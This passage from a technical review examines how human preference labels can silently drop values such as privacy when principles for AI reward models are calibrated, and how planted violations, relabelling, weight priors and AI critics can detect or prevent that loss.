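Elhassan and colleagues also compared how well different features predict the clinicians' choices, using a pseudo-R² that is 0 if the features don't help and approaches 1 as the predictions become certain and correct. Scores for accuracy and harmlessness reached 0.551, while length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, reached 0.588. All the features together reached 0.731, well below the sum of the two, so the groups overlap considerably. Completeness also doesn't seem to be merely a surface feature, since an answer without a necessary warning is both less complete and less safe. The comparison shows that clinicians respond to presentation, or at least to things correlated with it, but it doesn't show that presentation distracts them from danger.

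The researchers propose reversing the label if a clinician chose answer A but gave B a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy, then refitting the Bradley-Terry formula to rank the models. This uses principles to correct labels, which the calibration methods described earlier do not allow. Because the rule relies on the clinicians' own scores, it is closer to correcting them than to overruling them, although nobody asked them whether they would rather keep the choice or the score. The rule is also crude, since taken literally it would reverse a choice of a much safer answer that was slightly less accurate. It also can't correct a label if the clinician missed the problem both when choosing and when scoring.

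The corrected ranking moved several cautious models up and some persuasive ones down. The researchers warn against reading it as a ranking of safety, because clinicians did not judge every model on the same cases. Models that could read images, for example, more often faced difficult tasks such as interpreting heart traces. The most preferred model had harmlessness failures in 18.0% of its ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most preferred, but different cases could also account for some of that gap. The scores in the table above, by contrast, come from the same clinician looking at two answers to the same question.

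### Disagreement and inconsistency

Annotators also disagree for reasons other than overlooking something. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowd workers as hateful, offensive or normal. They examined 950 posts on which the workers disagreed. In 405 of these (42.6%), all three workers thought the post was harmful but disagreed about whether it was hateful or offensive.

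The highlighted words are rare evidence of what the workers noticed. If one worker had missed a slur that another saw, the two should have highlighted different words. For pairs of workers who gave the same post different labels, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had highlighted. The average was 0.59, about the same as the 0.57 for pairs who agreed on the label. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. They had evidently noticed the same things but drawn the line between offence and hatred in different places.

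In such cases, a majority vote removes the dissenting worker's judgment, whether that worker applied a stricter standard or misread the post. Muhumuza and colleagues accept that, with three workers per post, they can't rule out misreading. Two people can also highlight the same word and both miss the writer's sarcasm. But for most of these posts, disagreement about standards is a better explanation than inattention.

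They also trained a model on the majority labels, and its accuracy was 80% on posts where the workers had agreed and 58% where they had not. Training on the full split of votes did not help, and training on each worker's labels separately slightly lowered accuracy on the disputed posts. They see this as a sign that combining votes does the harm. The gap may be partly an effect of the test. When three workers split two to one on a post, another three might easily have voted the other way, so even an excellent model would often differ from the recorded majority.

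Individual annotators also contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of nearly identical items scored by the same annotator. In PRISM, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs, and in PluriHarms they did so in 240 of 673. One annotator gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Demographic and psychological traits explained little or nothing about who was inconsistent, so a developer could not easily screen such people out.

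Only a small part of this inconsistency looks like oversight. The researchers attributed four of the 44 contradictory ratings of identical exchanges in PRISM to measurement faults, such as confusion about the task. In one of these, the model had repeated the user's prompt, and the annotator scored that response 1 on one occasion and 47 on another, which suggests careless reading the second time. The sample is tiny, and it could reveal only what an annotator missed on one occasion but not on another.

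High agreement between annotators does not rule out shared oversights either. In the checklist study, the crowd workers agreed well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even though the researchers found several times as many errors in the later sample. The workers could agree so well partly because most of them saw nothing wrong.

### How often annotators notice

Rates vary widely across the studies that compare searchers with an independent check. The table's figure for the crowd workers is the rate at which they marked errors divided by the researchers' rate, on the generous assumption that every error the workers marked was real.

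| Who searched | What they looked for | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Game players | Items that appeared more than 1% of the time | 92% |
| Radiologists in a test session | Cancers in half of the cases | 88% |
| Radiologists in normal work | The same cancers in about 1% of cases | 70% |
| Crowd workers | Factual errors in cautious texts | 57% |
| Game players | Items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time | 27% |
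| Crowd workers | Factual errors in ordinary texts | 21% |
| Crowd workers | Factual errors in assertive texts | 9% |

The crowd workers' rates need adjusting because the researchers normally combined four judgments of each text by majority and took the average if there was a tie. If four people each notice 30% of errors independently, the combined rate is about 22%. On that assumption, the three rates in the table imply that an individual worker notices roughly 55% of errors in cautious texts, 30% in ordinary ones and 18% in assertive ones.

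By the earlier arithmetic, labels count against a principle when b(1 − q) exceeds ½, where q is the notice rate and b is the chance that someone who misses the fault picks the faulty response. This can't happen at a notice rate of 55%. At 30%, b would have to exceed 0.71, which is more than the values of 0.57 and 0.655 derived from people's dislike of hesitant answers and refusals. At 18%, b would have to exceed 0.61. So if people who miss an error favour the assertive response about as strongly as they avoid refusals, their labels would count against a principle of factual accuracy in assertive texts, but not in ordinary ones. The estimates are too rough to show that this reversal happens, but they make it plausible where a fault comes with a confident tone.

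All the people in the table knew what they were looking for, so annotators who only choose the better response may notice fewer factual errors than these crowd workers did. But a careful project may give annotators 10 or 15 minutes per pair instead of three.

None of these studies measured how often people notice a privacy leak, an unfair assumption or a missing warning while simply choosing between two responses. The rates for factual errors may be a poor guide to the rates for these problems. People can see that an email mentions a hospital appointment without looking anything up, so more of them might notice it than would notice a false date. A missing warning could be harder to notice than either, because there is nothing on the page to see.

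## How to find out whether a value was lost

A value can disappear from the calibrated list of principles, from the behaviour of the model trained with it, or from both. Agreement with held-out labels won't reveal either loss if the annotators who produced them overlooked the same value. A developer therefore has to examine principles one at a time, using some evidence from outside the labels.

### Which principles annotators side with

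Buyl and colleagues offer a detailed way to compare labels with principles. They took 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project in which about 1,000 Americans were asked to help draft principles for a model. GPT-4o applied each principle separately to 2,354 response pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They call a pair a consensus if at least one principle favours one response and none favours the other, and a conflict if principles favour different responses. In the remaining pairs, no principle favours either response.

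For consensus pairs, they count how often annotators chose the response that no principle favoured, which gives the 28.9% and 14.4% reported earlier. For conflicts, which make up 15% to 20% of the pairs, they take two principles at a time and count how often annotators sided with each. Suppose privacy and helpfulness conflict in 50 pairs and annotators choose the more private response in 10. Privacy then wins 20% of these conflicts. To turn many such figures into one ranking, Buyl and colleagues give each principle a priority weight, much as chess federations rate players:

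P(annotators side with c over d) = σ(w_c − w_d)

Here c and d are two conflicting principles, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. A principle that wins 20% of its conflicts with another has a weight about 1.39 lower than the other's. In the harmlessness data, the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty ranked highest, and those about helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech ranked lowest, which fits a dataset about avoiding harm.

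A principle may get a low weight because annotators overlooked the value behind it, or because they considered that value and found others more important. Looking at the individual conflicts helps distinguish the two, because they show which principles it lost to. If privacy loses mostly to principles about confidence or formatting, the developer has more reason to suspect an oversight than if it loses to a principle about preventing injury.

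All these figures depend on how GPT-4o interprets each principle, so a contradiction may be GPT-4o's error. Some of its verdicts are odd. In one published example, a user wants to find a rich man to exploit for money. One reply calls this approach unhealthy and advises caution, and the other asks whether the user might be happier doing something else. GPT-4o rated the first reply as better at protecting free speech. A single verdict like this can create a false conflict, or a false consensus, since a consensus needs only one principle.

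In the harmlessness data, other language models also chose against GPT-4o's consensus, DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 9.3%. GPT-4o did so in only 0.65%, but that compares it with its own verdicts. Suppose GPT-4o's consensus favours the wrong response in 10% of cases, regardless of what the annotators chose. If annotators really contradict the principles in a share t of cases, the measured share is 0.1 + 0.8t. The true shares would then be about 24% in the harmlessness data and 5.5% in PKU-SafeRLHF, and roughly two-thirds of the apparent contradictions in PKU-SafeRLHF would be GPT-4o's mistakes. Before drawing conclusions about annotators, a developer should have people check a sample of the contradicted pairs.

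### Oversight, unclear rules or real disagreement

After setting aside the contradictions caused by the judge's errors, the developer still has to explain the rest. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why annotators label the same text differently. Annotators may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, which would include overlooking something, and the remedy is better training and checks. The rules may be unclear, in which case they need to be clarified. Or the annotators may hold different values, in which case someone has to decide whose values count.

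Their method builds a simple model of each annotator. Software first marks which features a text contains, such as a mention of a weapon. The method then learns which features, or combinations of them, lead that annotator to label a text unsafe. It assumes a text is safe unless some feature counts against it. When the annotators were language models, the method correctly predicted 71% to 83% of their labels.

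The researchers then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 conversations with a chatbot. Some raters misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, when they were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging a harmful remark, and the rules did not say whether that was enough. Ratings also differed between groups. Most college-educated raters judged one conversation unsafe, apparently because the chatbot's suggestion of tea for a cough resembled medical advice, while most raters with a high-school education or less judged it safe.

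In a test with a known answer, the researchers told GPT-4o to label as "Alice", who treats weapons as safe, and as "Bob", who treats drugs as safe. The method recovered this difference from the labels alone. Alice's model relied on features about drugs, and Bob's relied on features about weapons.

But an annotator who never noticed any weapons would produce the same labels as Alice, and so the same model. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows what annotators disagree about but not why. The method is also limited to the features on its list, so if nobody listed "reveals someone's illness", it cannot detect that some annotators react to it.

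A developer could learn more about the cause by adding features that record where in a response something appears. If annotators object to a leak in the first paragraph but not in the last, they have probably missed some leaks, though a prominent leak may really be worse. The developer can then show annotators the suspicious pairs again, first pointing out the leak without comment and then stating whether the rules forbid it.

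| Main cause | After hearing about the leak | After also hearing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Many annotators switch to the discreet draft | Few further changes |
| Unclear rule | Few switch | Many switch |
| Real disagreement | Few switch | They switch only if they put the rule above their own view |

For comparison, a second group should judge the same pairs again without new information.

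### Judges with the same blind spot

Asking people again is expensive, so developers may prefer to have a second language model check the first. This works only if the two models miss different things. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven language models judge whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, by making small edits to the claims. Some edits, such as reordering clauses, should not change the verdict, while others should, because they extend the claim to more cases or make it sound more certain.

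At comparable settings, the judges on average kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to 56.1% of the edits that mattered, and the least sensitive responded to 9.3%. The judges responded least often to deleted hedges, as when "may improve" becomes "improves", changing their verdict after only 21% of those edits.

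With a sensitivity that low, agreement between judges means little. If two judges each respond to 21% of deleted hedges independently, they will agree in 67% of cases, and in more than 90% of those cases both will have missed the edit. If they tend to miss the same edits, they will agree even more often.

A weak judge can also make a value look rarer than it is. Suppose 30% of pairs in a dataset differ in whether a response overstates its evidence, and the judge detects 21% of these differences. The measured coverage of a principle against overstatement would be about 6%, so the default floor in Inverse Constitutional AI would remove the principle. The developer would then attribute the low coverage to the choice of pairs, although the judge caused it.

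The finding is particularly worrying for factual accuracy. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers found the fewest errors in texts that sounded assertive, and these seven models were worst at detecting when a claim became more assertive. If that holds for preference data, a model that checks people's labels may miss the same errors they did. However, scientific claims are a narrow subject, and a model that misses a deleted hedge might still detect a patient's name.

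Chen and colleagues used one family of models to write the edits, a second to check them and a third to judge them, to avoid testing models against their own opinions. Three people who didn't know which version was the original decided whether each edit changed what the claim asserted. They confirmed the intended change in 246 of 288 cases.

The human check also showed that edits that were supposed to be harmless often changed the meaning of sentences. The model had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add an assertion, and people judged that 67% of the first batch of padded sentences had changed in meaning. Rewriting the instructions three times did not solve the problem, but a program that rejected a fixed list of phrases reduced the share to 11%. Anyone who edits responses to test for a lost value could make a similar mistake.

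### Recovering rules from artificial data

Findeis and colleagues directly tested whether Inverse Constitutional AI recovers values known to be in the labels. They built three artificial datasets of 30 pairs each, using three rules per dataset and ten pairs per rule. The rules for the first dataset were about pets, colours and ice cream, topics on which language models should have no strong views. In the second, the labels favoured truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those labels.

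A judge with the resulting constitution matched the labels better than a judge without one in the first and third datasets. In the second, the judge without one already did well. The published constitutions mostly resemble the original rules. One from the reversed dataset even includes an instruction to choose the response with incorrect details about the US capital.

The lists for pets, colours and ice cream are less tidy. The researchers describe the colour rule as preferring green to blue, but two of the three published lists favour blue, so either the description or the lists presumably have the colours reversed. The worst-performing list mentions no colour, but includes a principle about "stability and confidence in clothing choice", which may reflect how the model had described one of the T-shirts. So even a rule that decides a third of the labels can appear in a list in a form its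 author would hardly recognise.

These tests don't show what happens to rare or overlooked values. Each rule covers a third of the pairs, more than three times the default floor, and the labels always follow it, as if annotators noticed every relevant difference. The researchers also tested each constitution on the same pairs they had used to build it, which is reasonable for a demonstration of the basic idea. Finding the point at which a value disappears would require lowering both the share of pairs its rule covers and how often annotators notice the relevant difference.

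### Planting violations

One way to do this is to plant violations in a real dataset. For privacy, the test could work as follows:

1. Start with 10,000 labelled pairs in which neither response reveals anything private.
2. Pick a share f of the pairs at random. In each, add a leak to one response and a harmless detail of similar length to the other, and toss a coin to decide which response gets the leak.
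3. Replace the labels on these pairs with simulated ones, drawn from the earlier model with notice rate q and probability b of picking the leaking response after missing the leak.
4. Add the privacy principle to the candidates by hand and run the calibration method without changing its settings.
5. Record whether the principle survives, what weight it gets, and how often the finished list picks the discreet response in new pairs with planted leaks.
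6. Repeat with new random draws, then change f, q and b.

Repeating each setting 200 times would give a margin of error of at most seven percentage points for the share of runs in which the principle survives. The developer should also run the test without adding the principle by hand, to see whether the language model proposes it. People should confirm that every planted leak reveals something private. They should also check that the edits haven't made the text clumsy, because annotators and judges may react to the clumsiness.

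The earlier formulas predict some of the results:

| Coverage f | Notice rate q | b | Agreement | Inverse Constitutional AI | Regression weight without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 0.8 | 92% | Deletes the principle | 2.44 |
| 15% | 90% | 0.8 | 92% | Keeps it if it ranks high enough | 2.44 |
| 15% | 30% | 0.5 | 65% | Keeps it if it ranks high enough | 0.62 |
| 15% | 30% | 0.8 | 44% | Deletes it | −0.24 |

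If the principle returns when coverage rises, as it does between the first two rows, the method was discarding it because it was rare. If it returns only when the notice rate rises, the method was counting oversights as votes. The test results might also contradict the formulas, because the formulas leave out the judge's errors and the competition between principles. For ICAI+, the earlier calculation suggests that a principle with 3% coverage will fail the first coverage check in about 55% of runs, and the test would show whether later steps make up for this.

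Simulated annotators can reveal how a method responds to oversights, but not how often people overlook things. For that, the developer needs real annotators, in three groups. The first group judges the planted pairs with no hint about privacy. The second sees a neutral note of what each response reveals. The third sees the same pairs with a harmless detail in place of the leak, such as "a scheduling clash" instead of "a hospital appointment". Let a, t and c be the shares of the three groups who choose the response without the leak or its harmless replacement. If people who miss a leak choose as the third group does, then a = q · t + (1 − q) · c, and the notice rate is

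q = (a − c) / (t − c)

For example, if a is 48%, t is 90% and c is 30%, annotators notice 30% of the leaks. With 500 choices in each group, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points.

Unlike the simulation, this calculation allows for people who see a leak and don't object to it. For example, t might be 90% because some people think the client deserves an explanation. If t is no higher than c, knowing about the leak doesn't make people avoid it, so annotators have not overlooked a value by their own standard. The calculation assumes that the harmless detail is as appealing as an unnoticed leak, and that people who spot a leak unaided react to it like people who read about it in a note.

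### Testing the reward model

A principle can stay on the list and still have little effect on the reward model that developers train with it. *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, a small student project, tests for this effect using 200 rejected responses from Anthropic's harmlessness data. GPT-4o-mini criticises and rewrites each response to follow a given principle, and the project measures how much the reward model's score changes on average. If the reward model has lost a value, its score should change little when responses are rewritten to respect that value.

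The project tested 20 principles on two reward models. Both reacted most to the principles about having good qualities and telling the truth, but the differences between principles were small. GPT-4o-mini has been trained to give answers people like, so almost any of its rewrites could raise the score by improving the style. The project also rescaled each model's results to add up to 1, so a model that hardly reacted to any principle could look the same as one that reacted strongly to all of them.

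A better version would make the smallest edit that removes a leak and compare its effect on the score with that of a harmless edit by the same model. If removing the hospital appointment raises the score by 0.1 and a harmless edit raises it by the same amount, the leak itself probably doesn't affect the score. If removing the appointment lowers the score and the harmless edit does not, the reward model is rewarding the leak.

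### Does a value without weight vanish from behaviour?

A language model may still protect privacy when its reward ignores privacy, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the main theoretical reason to expect that it won't. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the AI system's reward includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the system can raise one only by lowering another.

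They give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Suppose the four values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the reward covers only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources to those two, the total can rise to 20, when all four values are 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement will each be about 7.1 and the total will fall to 14.1. Optimising an incomplete reward can therefore help at first and do harm later.

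Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute missing from the reward will be at its minimum. The second gives the conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad: extreme trade-offs must eventually stop being worthwhile for the person, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example, the minimum of zero limits the damage.

The theorems make three assumptions that may not hold for language models. The first is that optimisation continues until the reward is as high as it can go. The second is that values compete, but a discreet email may be just as useful as one that mentions the hospital appointment. The third is that the system is connected to the person's values only through the reward, but a language model may have learned to be discreet from its original training text or from other training.

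Developers also usually penalise the language model during reinforcement learning for moving away from its starting version. The effect on an omitted value follows from a standard result. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(score/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If leaking responses score Δ higher than otherwise similar ones, then

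new odds of a leak = old odds × e^(Δ/λ)

Suppose the model leaks private information in 2% of its answers before training. If the reward doesn't depend on leaks or anything that accompanies them, Δ is zero and the rate stays at 2%, however weak the penalty. But when annotators missed 70% of the leaks and mostly liked the leaking drafts, the fitted weight was −0.24, so leaking responses score 0.24 higher. The leak rate would then rise to about 3% with λ at 0.5, 19% with λ at 0.1 and 72% with λ at 0.05. A model can therefore keep following a principle whose weight is zero, but even a small reward for violating it can make violations much more common if the penalty is weak. These figures assume that training reaches the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it.

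Experiments are consistent with both possibilities. When Bhatia and colleagues trained models on pairs that rarely differed in political stance, the models' stances usually changed little. In *PrivacyAlign*, however, Tamber and colleagues rewarded avoiding leaks but not completeness, and the trained model left out needed information more often. These two attributes compete directly, because the easiest way to avoid a leak is to say less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts a loss in this situation.

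Values that annotators do hold can also fail to reach the trained model. Buyl and colleagues compared the annotators' ranking of the 21 principles with the rankings implied by the choices of reward models and language models. Their measure is roughly the share of principle pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. The table shows this measure for Anthropic's harmlessness data.

| Model | Reward model | Language model before training | Language model after training |
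|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 14.3% | 69.0% | 71.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.5% | 39.1% | 43.9% |

The reward models came fairly close to the annotators, but training the language models with them did not bring the language models any closer. The small increases are within the margin of error, and the results on PKU-SafeRLHF were similar. However, the researchers only asked each language model which of two responses was better. They did not examine what the models wrote, which might have changed even though these judgments did not. The judgments also look unreliable for models this small. Before training, Mistral-7B went against GPT-4o's consensus in 8% of cases in the harmlessness data and 59% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

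Comparing overall rankings would also be a poor way to detect one lost value. Twenty-one principles form 210 pairs, and a principle that fell from first place to last would change the order of only 20 of them, or 9.5%, while the standard errors of the figures in the table range from four to eight percentage points. A developer should therefore compare the position of each principle separately. The Mistral reward model, for instance, gave respect for non-Western views much less priority than the annotators did.

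To measure the loss in behaviour, the developer needs leak rates from three models: the starting model, a copy trained with the privacy principle, and a copy trained the same way without it. If the copy without the principle leaks more than the starting model, the new training has eroded the value. If not, earlier training has preserved it so far. A gap between the two trained copies shows that the principle makes a difference, but the developer needs the starting model to tell whether one copy improved or the other got worse.

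Detecting rare failures takes many prompts. The developer would need about 1,100 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in leaks from 2% to 4%. Some of the prompts should make the leak useful, for example by asking for a convincing excuse for moving the meeting, because a model that withholds irrelevant private details may still reveal one that would improve the answer.

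## Ways to use labels without losing overlooked values

If someone restores a deleted principle by hand, the next round of calibration may delete it again. A lasting fix has to change how the method counts labels, who provides them, or which principles the labels can override. Some of these changes take a few lines of code, while others take hundreds of hours of annotators' time.

### Counting only the relevant pairs

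The easiest remedy is to drop the coverage floor and judge each principle only on the pairs it covers, with a margin of error. In the example with 10,000 pairs, the privacy principle matches 65 of the 100 labels it covers. The 95% confidence interval is 55% to 74%, entirely above 50%, so the principle stays. If a principle covers only two pairs and matches both labels, the interval is 34% to 100%. Because that range includes 50%, the developer can mark the principle as undecided. This keeps principles that match by chance off the list without treating a lack of evidence as evidence against the value.

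Clifford and colleagues go part of the way with ICAI+, which still has a coverage floor.

This remedy needs a lot of data. A developer needs about 85 covered pairs for an 80% chance of showing that a principle with 65% agreement does better than a coin toss. Getting that many takes about 8,500 labelled pairs if the value is at stake in 1% of them, or 85,000, about twice the size of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, if it is at stake in 0.1%. Dropping the floor also lets in more irrelevant principles. If a developer tests 400 of them, about ten will clear the margin by chance.

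The remedy helps if a value is rare and annotators who miss it choose roughly at random, but not if they prefer the leaking drafts.

### Starting from the authors' weight

Penalties usually pull weights towards zero, as the lasso does in *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026), a method for judging generated images. A developer can instead pull each weight towards a starting value w₀, chosen by the authors of the principles, by minimising

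average log-loss + (λ/2) · (w − w₀)²

The log-loss is the same −ln σ(w · v) as in the earlier regression. Setting the slope to zero gives

coverage × (σ(w) − agreement) + λ · (w − w₀) = 0

A starting weight of 1 means the authors expect annotators to agree with the principle in 73% of the pairs it covers. When coverage and λ are both 0.01, the equation simplifies to w + σ(w) = w₀ + agreement. The table shows the resulting weights for three principles that each cover 1% of the pairs.

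| Principle | Agreement | Pulled towards 0, λ = 0.01 | Pulled towards 1, λ = 0.01 | Pulled towards 1, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, when annotators miss most leaks | 65% | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| One that annotators really reject | 44% | −0.05 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| One that every label contradicts | 0% | −0.40 | 0.40 | −1.24 |

With λ at 0.01, the privacy principle keeps nearly all of its starting weight, but the rejected principle keeps about three-quarters. Even a principle that all 100 labels contradict still has a positive weight. If annotators who missed a leak picked the leaking draft 80% of the time, agreement with the privacy principle would be 44%. The formula would then give it the same 0.76 as the rejected principle, so the formula preserves overlooked values only if it also preserves unwanted ones.

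The labels have more influence on a principle's weight when the principle covers more pairs. With 44% agreement and λ = 0.01, the weight falls to zero once coverage reaches 17%.

The size of λ represents how sure the authors are. With 10,000 pairs, a λ of 0.01 means being 95% sure that the right weight is between 0.8 and 1.2, which few authors could justify. A λ of 0.001 widens that range to about 0.4–1.6. Because the log-loss is an average, the developer has to lower λ as the dataset grows, or extra labels will never reduce the authors' influence.

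Statisticians already use such targets. *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets* (2020) describes the method for linear and logistic regression. *Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) notes that even an incorrect target can improve an estimate if λ is well chosen.

Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, tested a similar idea on tables of data. They asked language models to guess regression coefficients, used the guesses as targets instead of zero, and tested the predictions on a different population, such as heart patients from another cohort. The guesses helped on four of five datasets, lowering the error by up to 7.9%. Control tests with shuffled guesses and reversed signs indicated that the content of the guesses mattered, not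 just having a nonzero target. But the choice between sets of guesses made more difference than the average benefit, and cross-validation was better at avoiding the worst set than at finding the best.

A developer can't rely on held-out agreement to choose w₀ or λ, because the held-out data come from the same source as the training data. Langseth and colleagues make this point about cross-validation in their own setting.

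The targets in *EcomWriteBench* don't solve this, because its general weights also come from labels. If annotators overlook a value in every category of task, its general weight will be too low, and the penalties will spread the error to each task. Equal weights matched 82.5% of held-out preferences and learned weights matched 89.0%, which suggests that a developer who ignored the labels and set all weights equal would lose 6.5 percentage points of agreement.

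### Principles that labels cannot change

A weighted principle can still be outweighed by other principles. If privacy has a weight of 0.62, a response that violates it can beat one that doesn't by doing better on warmth and formatting, provided their weights add up to more than 0.62. A developer who wants firmer protection can make privacy a limit, so that a response that violates it loses to one that doesn't, regardless of how they compare on other principles. A milder option is to set a minimum weight. *EcomWriteBench* uses the mildest form of this by banning negative weights, which sets the minimum at zero.

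Developers have long set fixed principles without basing them on annotator labels, as Bai and colleagues did in Constitutional AI. But judges can easily misapply such principles, as Sodhi and colleagues noted of the safety gates in their rubrics.

Misapplication is a particular problem for rare values. Suppose a judge detects all 100 leaks in the 10,000 pairs but also reports a leak in 2% of the other 9,900. The limit would then determine the outcome of 298 pairs, and 198 of them, about two-thirds, would contain no leak. Requiring the judge to quote the private detail, and a second judge to confirm it, should remove many of these false alarms.

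A limit also overrules annotators who saw the leak and accepted it. In Sam's case, a limit on revealing other people's illnesses would reject the draft that mentions the depression, even though the annotators stand by it. Whoever chooses the limits therefore needs a better justification than someone suggesting only starting weights. The developer could take limits from the law, which covers few of the relevant cases, or ask the public, as Collective Constitutional AI did. People asked about privacy in general can't overlook it as they would a line in an email, though they may endorse a rule whose consequences they would dislike. A short list of limits, each with a named author and a review date, would at least show where the developer has decided to overrule the labels.

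### Relabelling the rare cases

Carefully relabelling a whole dataset takes a long time, but relabelling only the pairs that one principle covers is practical. At 15 minutes each, the 100 privacy pairs take 25 hours, while all 10,000 pairs would take 2,500. The relabelled pairs should be used only to calculate the privacy principle's agreement with the labels, because a sample chosen for its leaks would make leaks look more common than they are.

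Relabelling only the 35 pairs in which the label contradicts the principle would bias the result. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cite a finding that annotators answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that rate held here, about nine of the 35 labels would switch by chance, which alone would raise agreement from 65% to 74%. Relabelling all 100 pairs avoids this bias, because chance switches would then occur in both directions and only pull agreement towards 50%.

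Experts can relabel pairs that require special knowledge, such as those about drug interactions. If annotators have already scored the responses for safety, Elhassan and colleagues' rule for reversing labels is cheaper, but it works only for dangers the annotators noticed.

An AI critic that points out flaws is cheaper than an expert. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an early one called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written, so that they knew where the bugs were. CriticGPT found many more of these bugs than other contractors did, even though those contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

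They then ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first annotator had rated "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. When the critic flagged a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Other contractors who re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

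The gap suggests that annotators miss flaws they would care about, but it doesn't measure how many. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and those answers were probably worse than average. Some contractors may also have believed in flaws that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues found that critics invented more bugs than people did, and that critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but also included more invented ones. People working with the critic invented fewer bugs than the critic alone.

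More recent experiments show when such help misleads people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers at Google DeepMind fact-check sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The workers saw different parts of an AI assistant's output for the 280 sentences about which it was least confident. Search results and quoted evidence raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's own verdict was right, and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made the workers significantly less accurate than unassisted workers when it was wrong.

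The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, unassisted workers from the same pool were 82.7% accurate, up from 75.1% in the first round. Showing workers the evidence alone then made no significant difference, and showing them the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A project that uses critics therefore has to keep comparing assisted annotators with unassisted ones.

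For the privacy pairs, these results favour a critic that quotes the line about the hospital appointment and leaves the verdict to the annotator. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labelling, warns that AI suggestions can reduce real differences between annotators, and recommends keeping each annotator's answers and reporting how much they disagree. The choice of annotators also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, while sceptics were more accurate overall, though they sometimes changed what was already right. Bonuses for the best performers made little difference.

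### Asking the annotators again

The earlier three-group test estimates the notice rate and can also correct the weight. In that example, 48% of annotators chose the discreet draft without help, and 90% chose it after reading a neutral note about the leak. The original labels imply a weight of ln(0.48/0.52), or −0.08, and the informed choices imply ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20.

The developer can use 2.20 as the starting weight w₀, basing it on informed annotators' choices instead of the authors' guess. This weight may be somewhat too high, because a note about a leak can make privacy seem more important than it would to someone who noticed the leak on their own. Three groups of 500 choices, at three minutes each, take 75 hours per principle, or 1,500 hours for 20 principles, so most developers would have to reserve the test for the principles they most suspect annotators overlooked.

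A cheaper version is to ask the original annotators to judge the covered pairs again, half with the note and half without. If 60% of those who first picked the leaking draft switch after reading the note, and 25% switch without it, the note accounts for the 35-percentage-point difference.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend another change to the question: letting annotators answer "unsure" and recording how often they do. Suppose annotators notice 30% of leaks, and half of those who miss one answer "unsure". If the others who miss it choose at random, the share of remaining labels that agree with the principle rises from 65% to 73%. If they pick the leaking draft 80% of the time, that share rises from 44% to 57%, so most labels would again support the principle. But someone who finds the leaking draft warmer has a reason to choose it and may not feel unsure, so the option probably helps least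 where the labels are most misleading.

### Rules with guarantees

A principle can survive calibration with a fair weight and still lose its effect when a developer trains a reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, study this problem with tools from voting theory. They treat each principle as a voter that compares responses, and ask whether a reward model trained on those votes respects two requirements, or axioms:

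- **Pareto optimality:** if every principle favours response A over response B, A gets the higher reward.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking of the responses matches the majority of principles on every pair, the rewards produce that ranking.

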